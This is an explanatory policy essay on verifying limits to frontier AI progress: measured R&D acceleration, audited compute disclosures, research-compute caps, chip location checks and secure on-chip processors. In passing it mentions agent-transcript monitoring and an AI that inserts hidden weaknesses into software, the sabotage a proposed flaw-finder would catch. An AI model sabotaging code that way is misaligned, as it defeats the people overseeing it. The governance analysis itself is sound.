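METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. A small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the acceleration. But the estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included other companies' models.

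Anthropic's own benchmark results suggest that its recent Mythos models began a faster trend, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026, according to IFP, an American think tank.

Automated research needs both software engineering and what IFP calls research taste, the ability to decide which experiments are worth trying. The length of engineering tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people, has doubled about every seven months. The evidence on taste is less clear, though it also shows signs of fast improvement. In one open-ended project on an unsolved problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, against 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. But according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of six models tested in November met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on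 tasks from its own work.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the strongest evidence of acceleration comes from well-defined tasks with checkable results. It is less certain how far the acceleration extends to messier work. AI agents would help a company a lot if it had plenty of ideas but too few people to pursue them, and might help less if it lacked good ideas or chips.

A limit on the pace of progress would be very hard to enforce with measurements like these. If a treaty allowed progress at up to 1.5 times the earlier pace, METR's range would run from clear compliance to almost double the limit, and METR had far more access than a rival government could expect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help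 other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check METR's reasoning either.

Anthropic has already run into this difficulty with its own threshold. Its safety policy sets extra conditions that apply once progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much, and AI, rather than extra computing, is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that it already has. The measurements may not get easier, since METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that research-related abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

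### Counting the computing that research uses

Computing is easier to count than progress. In November 2026 Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project proposed that AI companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing and let outsiders audit the result. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the process in detail:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, and who started it. Research jobs also carry their code and data, and a pointer to any AI agent that launched them. For jobs that run a model, the log names the model and, where customers or staff use it, notes whether the output later fed into training.
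2. The company converts all chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, because newer chips do more work in an hour.
3. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs into capabilities research and other uses, and estimate how much computing sat idle. Any work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety.
4. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 projects from outside capabilities research. It picks these at random, in proportion to the computing they used.
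5. An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

The pointers matter most for automated research. If one agent starts 500 experiments and some of those start further agents, the pointers let an auditor trace the whole tree back to its origin. Nobody could read all the records, though. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August, and each week its monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts, of which people review about 50. Auditors would have to rely on AI classifiers for most of the sorting and check samples by hand.

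Dean and Larsen illustrate the effect of a limit with two disclosures for an imaginary company. Between the two, capabilities research falls from 66% of the company's computing to 20%, counting the customer work that the company later trains on.

| Use of computing | Without a limit | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work later used for training | 2% | 1% |
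| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Research that doesn't advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Software that checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The limit is easier to accept than a shutdown because it leaves no more of the company's chips idle than before and lets the company serve more customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), who introduced the plan on the AI Futures Project's blog, estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. They call the estimate rough and want governments to use the year to negotiate something more durable, such as Plan A.

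Dean and Larsen don't think the basic process is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under a limit would have strong reasons to game it. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure, but nobody has tried such an audit yet. If the figure means 6% of all the company's computing, a company that declared 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%, which is 30% more than it declared. Dean and Larsen worry most about research on computers outside the company and capabilities work labeled as something else, since both can happen without an outright lie. They want false reports to carry legal liability, for instance by including the figures in financial disclosures.

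A company can also cheat when it converts its chips to the common unit. Suppose it does its capabilities research on 1,000 new chips, each worth four H100s, and serves customers with 8,000 H100s. Research then uses a third of its computing. If the company rates each new chip at only two H100s, the share drops to 20%. MTOPS ratings had a similar weakness, because a formula from one generation of computers gave inaccurate ratings for the next. If the company publishes its conversion ratios, outsiders can at least dispute them. An auditor can also recalculate old disclosures with better ratios if the company has kept its logs.

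Limits on things other than research computing would need much the same audit. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that a company can evade almost any rule by breaking it on chips that auditors cannot see. So auditors have to check that the known chips did the declared work and that the company has no others. Lifland also warns against delaying only the large training runs, because researchers would keep improving their algorithms in the meantime. The company could then use all the improvements at once when it resumed training, or a rival could steal them.

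### Why a share is not a speed

A cap on the share of computing that goes to research doesn't cap the amount. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate, the stock of chips in use would eventually grow at the same rate. The table shows a company that starts with 100 units of computing and grows 2.5-fold a year.

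| Years after the cap | Total computing | Research without a cap (66%) | Research with a cap (20%) | Share that would hold research at 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 66 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 250 | 165 | 50 | 8% |
| 2 | 625 | 413 | 125 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 1,563 | 1,031 | 313 | 1.3% |

The company obeys the cap throughout, yet after about 16 months it uses as much computing for research as it did before the cap began. If better algorithms also make each unit of computing three times as productive every year, the company regains its earlier research capacity in about seven months. In this simple model, the cap delays growth by a fixed period without changing the growth rate. A real cap might also slow the search for better algorithms, which would lengthen the delay.

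Most of the delay would also come too early. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says a constant share would add most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would prefer to have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems could help with safety research. It suggests adjusting the shares as measured capabilities change, but the rule would then again depend on measuring progress.

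A simpler revision would cap the number of H100-hours spent on research instead of research's share of computing. The log already records those hours, but the company would have to disclose its total computing, which rivals would like to know. Accuracy is a bigger problem. To hold research at 20 units, auditors would have to enforce a share of 3.2% after two years, and an error of 6% of all computing would be almost twice that allowance.

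### How much computing a discovery takes

Even an accurate cap helps only if research needs a lot of computing. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pre-training innovations used in two openly released models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and worked out the speed of the hardware.

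Many innovations needed very little computation. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips. By the Commission's assumptions, a single H100 could repeat them in under a day. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and didn't require training a full model. Some of these still needed powerful hardware for a short time. One method for spreading a model's training over many chips needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s, so a limit on hardware would have covered it, but a limit on total operations would not.

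Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have made under a cap on computing. They could have made about half with no more computing than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, and about half with no more than eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that caps on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A 20% cap on research computing would be a weak limit. A company with 100,000 H100s could still use 20,000 of them for research, enough to repeat the transformer paper's experiments more than 20,000 times a day. If it hid another 1% of its computing, it could run about 1,000 more repetitions a day.

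But those figures overstate what a small amount of computing can do. Barnett counted only published experiments, not the failures that came before them or the later tests at larger scale. The study also left out work at closed companies and all training after pre-training, including most reinforcement learning. And among innovations that took more than negligible computing, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, the median one would take 10^24 operations. The same 20,000 chips would need more than a day for each, so the company could attempt only about 300 a year.

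If both 2.5-fold trends continued, a fixed share of computing would support roughly the same number of innovations every year, so capping research at that share would limit its speed after all. This depends on why the experiments grew. New discoveries may need more computing because the easy ones are gone. Or researchers may have used more computing because they had more, in which case they could use less under a cap. Barnett thinks growing hardware was probably at least part of the reason, and that scarcity could push researchers towards ideas that take less computing to test.

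### Would a shortage of chips hold back AI researchers?

AI agents make this disagreement more important, because a company can add researchers far faster than it can add chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a simple model in which software progress depends on both research labour (L), whether human or AI, and computing for experiments (C):

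progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

If a company cut research from 66% to 20% of its total computing and kept the same research labour, progress would fall to about 58% of its previous rate. It could fall to 30% if the labour shrank in proportion, which is possible because AI researchers run on the same chips. AI that made research labour about 2.7 times more productive would cancel the drop to 58%.

Tadepalli uses the model to dispute METR's finding that AI accounts for 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But when a company's researchers have more ideas to test, it has good reason to buy more computing for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that counting this increase brings AI's contribution below 50%, and concludes that limits on research computing would be more effective than METR's figure suggests.

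Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disagree about how much faster research labour would have to become to double the pace of progress. Anthropic has suggested about ten times the gain it observes, which Redwood Research takes to mean roughly a 40-fold acceleration. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a guess of about fivefold. A cap on research computing would greatly slow progress if Anthropic is right, because extra AI researchers would achieve little without more chips. If the lower figure is right, better AI researchers could make up for much of the computing lost to the cap.

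METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Computing could still be an important constraint, because Anthropic's supply of it was growing during the period METR studied. None of these studies observed a leading company doing automated research under a tight cap on computing, and we would need to observe one to learn how well AI researchers economise. For now, it seems reasonable to expect a cap to slow research substantially at first, and less as agents get better at choosing experiments.

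### One project under different rules

Work that serves both safety and capabilities is the hardest to classify. Suppose a company's agents use 1% of its computing to train a model to find flaws in programs written by other models. The company could use the model to catch an AI that inserts a hidden weakness into its software, which would make AI safer. It could also use the model to score attempts in reinforcement learning, which would make the next model a better programmer.

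Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the whole 1% counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer counting too much to counting too little, because companies will redescribe their work to fit any exemption. Counting broadly protects the cap but discourages the project. A company that has already used its 20% must give up other capabilities research to make room, and may decide that the flaw-finder isn't worth it. Gan (2026) builds an economic model of this choice in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* and finds that committing early to fixed shares does little harm unless safety work also advances capabilities, as this project does.

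A company could instead label the project as safety research and hope that nobody objects. In Dean and Larsen's example, research outside capabilities takes 11% of the computing, so this project would be one-eleventh of it. The chance that 30 random picks would include it is:

1 − (1 − 1/11)^30 ≈ 94%

A project a tenth of that size would have only a 24% chance of appearing in any one disclosure, but would almost certainly appear within a year if disclosures were fortnightly. The company might have used the results by then. Westover and Sheffield treat work that uses little computing as negligible, but half of Barnett's innovations would have fitted on eight chips. An audit of computing will therefore be much better at limiting how much research a company does than at finding small but important experiments.

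Plan A would avoid most of the classification by making the research public. Anyone could see roughly what an AI company's researchers see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. The plan's designers call this total research transparency. The weights and customers' data would stay secret. Outsiders could examine the flaw-finder, debate its uses and, if worried, ask governments to restrict it. Nobody would need a perfect definition in advance, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, whose author works at METR. Competitors' researchers would have the expertise and the motive to notice a violation.

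METR's experience shows that outsiders now lack direct access to AI companies' information. METR had to send companies specific questions and justify each piece of information it wanted to publish, and the companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. One person compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints.

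Full transparency would destroy the value of the companies' trade secrets and give up much of America's lead over China. It would also give the flaw-finder to every competitor, including any secret project. The AI Futures Project has suggested a smaller version, in which American companies would have to use at least 25% of their computing for safety research and publish the results and most of the code. The flaw-finder could then use this computing whatever its purpose, because a company that did capabilities research there would pay for all of it and share the benefit with its rivals. But a company might keep its best methods out of published experiments, which would make the safety research less relevant to its real models. The group would therefore start the requirement at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used it all for capabilities.

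Governments could also restrict the AI that does the research. They could let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, or they could freeze the capability of models used for research at a chosen level. The nine-month rule has more effect when progress is fast. A nine-month-old model would be about a third as useful as the newest one if models' usefulness as researchers doubled every six months, and less than a twentieth as useful if it doubled every two months.

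This rule is easier to apply to the flaw-finder, because the project is AI research whether it serves safety or capabilities, and the company has to use older models either way. The ambiguity returns if governments exempt safety research, which they might want to do because that is where they would most like the best models to help. Auditors would also have to recognise AI research in the records of what agents did. Customers would still have access to the newest models, so a researcher could give the work to an outside firm, or to a rival's model, and bring the results back. An auditor without access to those customers' conversations might never find out.

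elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate a cap on research computing as about as good as a delay on using new models, or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. The cap would slow research immediately, and the delay would matter more as AI researchers improved. The same log could support both, since it records which model each agent ran as well as the chip-hours. For a treaty, though, each government would have to let the other's inspectors, or someone both trusted, read a record of nearly everything its researchers had tried. Replay could confirm selected entries, but an inspector would still have to understand an experiment to know what it was for.

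## Checks built into AI chips, and the chips they do not cover

An auditor who reads a company's computing logs learns nothing about chips missing from them. Export officials can similarly lose track of a chip once it leaves a warehouse in Malaysia and no longer appears in sales records. One solution is to build the check into the chip, so that it can show where it is or what it has been doing, whoever owns it. Location checks are the most developed, because the United States wants to stop smugglers from taking its AI chips to China.

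### Locating a chip by the time it takes to answer

GPS is little use for this. Its signals are weak inside a data centre and an owner can fake them, which is why the method in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* relies on time instead. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* sets out how it works:

1. Each chip holds a secret key for signing messages.
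2. A "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If the reply takes a time t and signals travel at speed v, the distance d between the server and the chip satisfies:

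d ≤ v × t / 2

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km in a vacuum. A cautious verifier would use the higher speed, because a smuggler might have a radio link. If a server in Singapore signals a chip and gets a reply 6 milliseconds later, the chip must be within 900 km, since the signal travels both ways in that time. The southern tip of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 2,000 km away, so the chip is not there or on the Chinese mainland. Several servers in different cities would narrow the area further.

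The owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther from every server. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that if the area where the chip could be grows too large, that is itself suspicious. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 design paper, rates the method as harder to fake than GPS but less precise.

The lack of precision matters near borders. Hong Kong and Shenzhen are about 30 km apart, and a signal in fibre makes the round trip in 0.3 milliseconds, a difference easily hidden by ordinary network delays. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November for Beijing to approve their import. Response times measured from a server in Singapore could not show whether the chips had crossed into Shenzhen.

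An AI treaty would need even more precise location checks. An export official wants to know that a chip is not in China, whereas a treaty would allow chips in China but require them to stay in a declared building. To confirm that a chip is within 15 km, a server would need a reply within 0.1 milliseconds, so the server would have to be at or near the site. The host country would have to allow a foreign server there and let someone check that nobody had moved it.

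The method also has a weakness that extra servers cannot fix, because the delay limits how far away the key can be, not the chip. Someone who extracted the key could put a copy on a cheap computer in Singapore, answer every request from there, and use the chip in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart call protecting the key the main security issue. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose instead recognising each chip by its physical quirks, since no two chips are exactly alike. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips in small tests, but a working system would have to tell apart millions.

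### What CSET found about tracking exported chips

The most thorough assessment of location checks is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a September study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It is about export control, and it starts from smuggling on a scale that chipmakers long denied. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

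*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If they were all H100s, working together at the speed that MIRI's draft treaty assumes, they could perform 10^26 operations in under three days. But the estimate comes from a statistical model built on little more than ten known schemes. Jacob Feldgoise, who worked on the CSET study, told Tavenner that it matters a great deal whether 50% or 90% of smuggling is hidden. With the same known cases, the total would be five times larger at 90% than at 50%.

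In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips to China by three routes: university purchases, shipments through Southeast Asia, and the companies behind an importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips. A location check would be most useful against the Southeast Asian route, where a buyer declares one country and sends the chips to another.

CSET compared five ways of finding a chip: visits by inspectors, chips sent in by post for inspection, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. It judged them on whether an outsider could verify the result, how accurate and secure they were, and whether regulators could repeat them. Only visits and the timed replies described above met all four criteria. CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. Visits did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any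 of them.

That is a strong result for timed replies, but CSET is cautious about what they would achieve. They would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, and CSET says their shortcomings have received too little attention. CSET would have inspectors follow up the leads in person. It also wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and a trusted third party to run the servers. The US Commerce Department would certify that third party. This is reasonable for an American export rule, but China would be very unlikely to accept it in a treaty.

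A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company's customers or belong to a cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* therefore separates checks on location, user and use. A limit on AI development is mainly about use, so even complete location data would only show inspectors where to look.

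### The American bill and the objections to it

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 but not yet law, would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed.

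The Chip Security Act leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department. The version that a House committee passed in March would give the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Regular audits at the buyer's site would count, so the department could satisfy the law without any new technology. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random audits, so a buyer who knew the date could bring missing chips back for it. Because the technology changes quickly, it is useful that officials could replace a failed method without going back to Congress, but the same freedom would let them choose a weak one.

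The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, opposed the tracking requirement in March as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but its staff had told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that of course the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips to use its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, so feasibility no longer looks like the main obstacle, although a determined smuggler may be able to defeat a tool that works with honest customers.

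Chipmakers also worry about backdoors, meaning hidden ways into a chip that a spy or criminal could use. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, replies that companies would hold the location data and alert the authorities only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It contrasts this arrangement with the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s that let the police read private messages. This reply addresses privacy fairly well, but it does less to reassure a foreign government, which has to consider what the US government might order a company to add later.

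Beijing has raised this concern. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. A location check alone might alarm a buyer because regulators could later combine location data with other functions to slow down or lock a chip remotely, a possibility that IAPS's own design paper mentions. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* considers the commercial risk that controls inside American chips could reduce trust in American technology generally.

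### A sealed processor beside the chip

Location checks leave the work itself unexamined. A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or FlexHEG, would put a second, secure processor next to the AI chip to check or restrict what it does. In the version that Scher and Thiergart outline, the process could go like this:

1. An installer connects the secure processor to the AI chip and seals them in an enclosure that detects tampering.
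2. The data centre's operator declares a job, including its program, its data and the chips that will work on it.
3. While the job runs, the secure processor saves snapshots of the AI chip's memory.
4. It compares the snapshots with the declared job and signs a statement if they match. It can also block connections to chips outside an approved group.
5. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, it destroys the chip.

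Suppose a treaty allowed chips to exchange data quickly only in groups of 128. A FlexHEG could enforce the limit by blocking fast connections to a 129th chip, and outsiders would not need to read the program. In Plan A, inspectors would enforce the limit by removing cables and capping traffic, and would have to return to check that nobody had replaced the cables.

This design's flexibility is the reason to take it seriously if AI will change before a treaty arrives. The rule is in the secure processor's software, so governments could keep the same hardware and replace a limit on the size of groups with a limit on how far a model may learn from its users. They would first have to agree on who could issue the new software. If Washington could do it alone, it could remotely shut down Chinese data centres. If both governments had to sign each update, either could block a tighter rule, as either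 could in MIRI's draft treaty.

A device attached to a chip also cannot check some things, such as whether a developer later used an approved model's answers to train another model.

Data centre owners might be able to afford losing some chips to false alarms. The draft treaty's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s is roughly $31,000 per chip. If 1% of the enclosures in a 100,000-chip data centre destroyed their chips by mistake each year, the owner would lose 1,000 chips worth about $31 million, out of a total of more than $3 billion. Repairs may be a bigger nuisance, because large clusters have frequent faults and a technician could not open a sealed enclosure to replace a bad memory chip.

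Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEGs in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. They also listed FlexHEGs among the tools whose development has to begin early. Retrofitting is important because any mechanism that works only in new chips leaves out every chip already sold.

### How fast old chips stop mattering

The size of that gap depends on how quickly the world's stock of chips grows. Suppose all the computing ever sold grows 2.5-fold a year, which is the rate that Epoch AI estimates for recent sales. If every new chip has the mechanism from today, the share of computing in older chips after n years is:

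share = 1 / 2.5^n

That leaves 40% of the world's computing uncovered after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. At that rate, the mechanism would not cover more than 90% until about two and a half years after the first protected chips were made.

Delay makes the gap much larger. The table sets today's stock at 100 units and shows what happens if the mechanism starts later.

| When new chips get the mechanism | Computing sold without it | Its share of all computing four years from now |
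|---|---|---|
| Now | 100 | 3% |
| In one year | 250 | 6% |
| In two years | 625 | 16% |
| In three years | 1,563 | 40% |

The first year of delay adds 150 units of unprotected computing, the second 375 and the third 938. A team that spends three years perfecting its mechanism therefore leaves almost 16 times as much computing unprotected as a team that ships a mechanism now. This is a good argument for putting a simple mechanism into chips early, provided that software updates can improve it later.

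The calculation assumes that no chips are retired. Chips fail, and owners scrap old ones that use too much electricity for the work they do, so the share of old chips would fall faster than calculated. However, a government that planned to cheat might hoard old chips because they have no built-in checks.

The falling share of the world's computing that comes from old chips is also only partly reassuring. It helps if the danger is a secret project overtaking everyone else, because a project using those chips would have less and less of the total. But if the danger is anyone reaching a certain level of capability, the amount of old computing matters more than its share. If algorithms need two-thirds less computation every year, then three years from now 100 units of old chips could do what would take 2,700 units today.

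Software can help with some chips already in use, as Nvidia's location tool does, but smugglers will not install it. The calculation also assumes every manufacturer takes part. If a fifth of new computing came from manufacturers that refused, the uncovered share would be 52% after one year, 33% after two and 25% after three, and would never fall below 20%.

### Chinese chips and the problem of trust

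The most obvious chipmakers outside an American scheme are in China. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called for AI hardware and software that China completely controls. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find that the American decision to sell H200 chips to China helps Chinese companies train models in the short term but does not appear to slow the country's effort to replace American technology.

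Huawei is the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. Cambricon is a smaller rival, and Alibaba and Baidu also design their own. Estimates of output differ widely. The Center for AI Safety has used a figure from 2025 of 200,000 chips a year for Huawei. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026, and it later reported a target of 500,000 chips for Cambricon. The 910C's peak speed is roughly four-fifths of an H100's, so Huawei's target would equal about 480,000 H100s in one year, more than smugglers are thought to have brought into China in two years.

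CSIS cites an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. If this is true, an inspector who counted only chips made in Chinese factories would badly underestimate how many AI chips Huawei could assemble.

Memory may limit Chinese output more than processors do. Most AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of it, and the United States has restricted its sale to China since December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, might produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per chip, that would supply 250,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, well under half of the company's target. Stockpiles or Huawei's own memory would have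 to supply the rest. Inspectors could use the same arithmetic, since a factory that received 2 million stacks should be able to account for about 250,000 chips.

Even if American and Chinese manufacturers agreed to add security features, each government would still have to decide whether to believe what the other's chips reported. An American chip in an American data centre may have an excellent secure processor, but its designer is subject to American law, and Washington could ask the company to keep a copy of every signing key. The company could then sign any statement the government wanted. China would therefore learn almost nothing from the chip's signature, and the United States would have the same problem with a Huawei chip in Shenzhen.

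American chips in China are a different case, because the United States trusts the company that makes them and the suspected cheater does not control that company. Export controls deal with this case, so location checks look more promising for them than for a treaty. But China could avoid the checks by buying Huawei's chips instead, and the more an agreement relied on features inside American chips, the more reason China would have to stop using those chips.

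Inspectors from each country could examine the other's chip designs, then cut open random chips from the production line to check that they match. This would reveal an extra circuit but not whether someone had copied a key at the factory, so both sides would also have to watch the machines that create the keys, or use chips that generate their own keys after leaving the factory. This might be easier for a few million small security processors than for every AI chip, because a simple processor is easier to examine and neither side would need to reveal its best designs.

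### What counts as an AI chip

Any scheme must also specify which chips it covers. Scher and Thiergart suggest excluding chips that are not for AI, much as American export rules do. Those rules rate a chip mainly by its peak operations per second, adjusted for the length of the numbers it handles. MIRI's draft treaty measures computing power in H100s. These measures suit chips that resemble an H100, but three newer kinds of chip do not resemble it.

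One example is the wafer-scale chip. Manufacturers normally print many chips on a disc of silicon, called a wafer, and cut them apart. The American company Cerebras keeps almost the whole wafer as a single chip, the WSE-3. The table shows how many H100s the WSE-3 equals, depending on what an inspector counts.

| Measure | H100s that one WSE-3 equals |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 0 |
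| Fast memory of any kind | 0.55 |
| Peak operations, counting only work actually done | About 16 |
| Peak operations, as advertised | About 126 |
| Speed of reading memory | About 6,300 |

The two figures for operations differ because Cerebras's advertised speed includes multiplications by zero, which the chip skips. The lower figure is an estimate that assumes it can skip none. One wafer would therefore be almost exactly at the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft by the lower figure and far above it by the advertised one. The draft's readers might never notice that the result depends on which figure is used. An inspector who tracked shipments of high-bandwidth memory would miss the wafer, because its 44 gigabytes of memory are part of the chip. Cerebras's machines can also keep a larger model's weights in ordinary memory nearby and feed them to the wafer as needed, so a limit on fast memory would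 not restrict training either.

Other chips are of normal size but also rely on memory inside the chip. The first chip from the American company Groq has 230 megabytes of it and no high-bandwidth memory. About 42 of these chips equal 16 H100s in peak 8-bit operations, but together they can read their memory more than 60 times as fast as the H100s can. Reading speed usually limits how quickly a model can answer in a single conversation, because the chips have to read the weights again for each new token. A count of operations would therefore treat the two clusters as equal, although the Groq cluster could answer far faster.

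The Groq cluster is limited by its memory, which totals less than 10 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion weights, at one byte each, would need more than 300 of these chips. Registering clusters by memory as well as speed, as Rahman recommends, would correctly rate the small cluster as poorly suited to training a large model. But it would not show how well the cluster could run a small model, which matters more as developers get better results from extra inference.

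Counting operations works least well for a chip with the model built into its circuits. In February 2026 Taalas, a Canadian company, presented one that runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, at about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so the chip performs around 2.7 × 10^14 operations a second, about a seventh of an H100's peak. An H100 serving one user would produce only about 400 tokens a second with the same model, because it would have to read 8 gigabytes of weights from memory for every token. The Taalas chip would therefore look minor in a register based on operations, and it would not appear in one based on high-bandwidth memory.

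But a hard-wired chip can't train a new model, because nobody can rewrite its main weights after manufacture. No sealed enclosure can match that benefit for Plan A. Scher and Thiergart include inference-only chips among the things worth developing early. A data centre full of hard-wired chips would need far less monitoring than one full of H100s. The chips could still generate training data for a model elsewhere, though their own model would soon be out of date. Customers would also have to accept a model that is months old when the chip arrives.

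A revised definition could rate each chip by whichever quality makes it most useful. With R for peak operations, B for the speed of reading memory and M for the amount of memory a chip can use, and with an H100 as the standard:

rating = the largest of R / R(H100), B / B(H100) and M / M(H100)

This would bring wafers and Groq's chips into the register, but also hardware that nobody wants to inspect. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for games, reads its memory about half as fast as an H100, so a games café with 30 of them would reach the 16-chip limit. The formula would also rate the WSE-3 as more than 6,000 H100s, which is far too high as a measure of its capacity for training. The formula might work for deciding who must register, with a separate test for what each registered machine may do.

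For that test, inspectors could run a few standard training and inference jobs on a sample of every new chip and rate the chip by the results. A measured speed is harder to distort than a theoretical one, but manufacturers would tune their chips for whichever jobs the inspectors chose, so the parties would have to change the jobs every year or so. The treaty should probably set the date of each review in advance, so that an outdated test doesn't stay in use the way MTOPS did.

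### Devices and inspections that do not depend on the maker

Some checks work no matter who made the chip. A network tap records traffic from a Huawei chip as well as from an Nvidia one, and inspectors can count chips of any kind. The table compares these methods with the built-in ones.

| Method | Works on chips already sold? | Whom must the other side trust? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
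| Timed location replies | Often, through software, if the owner cooperates | The chip's maker and whoever runs the servers | The rough position of a chip's key |
| FlexHEG | Possibly, if engineers can fit it later | Whoever made the secure processor | Whether a chip kept to a declared job |
| Network tap and replay | Yes | Jointly approved devices and the replay computer | Whether declared work produced the recorded traffic |
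| Visits and cameras | Yes | Its own inspectors | How many chips are in a declared building |

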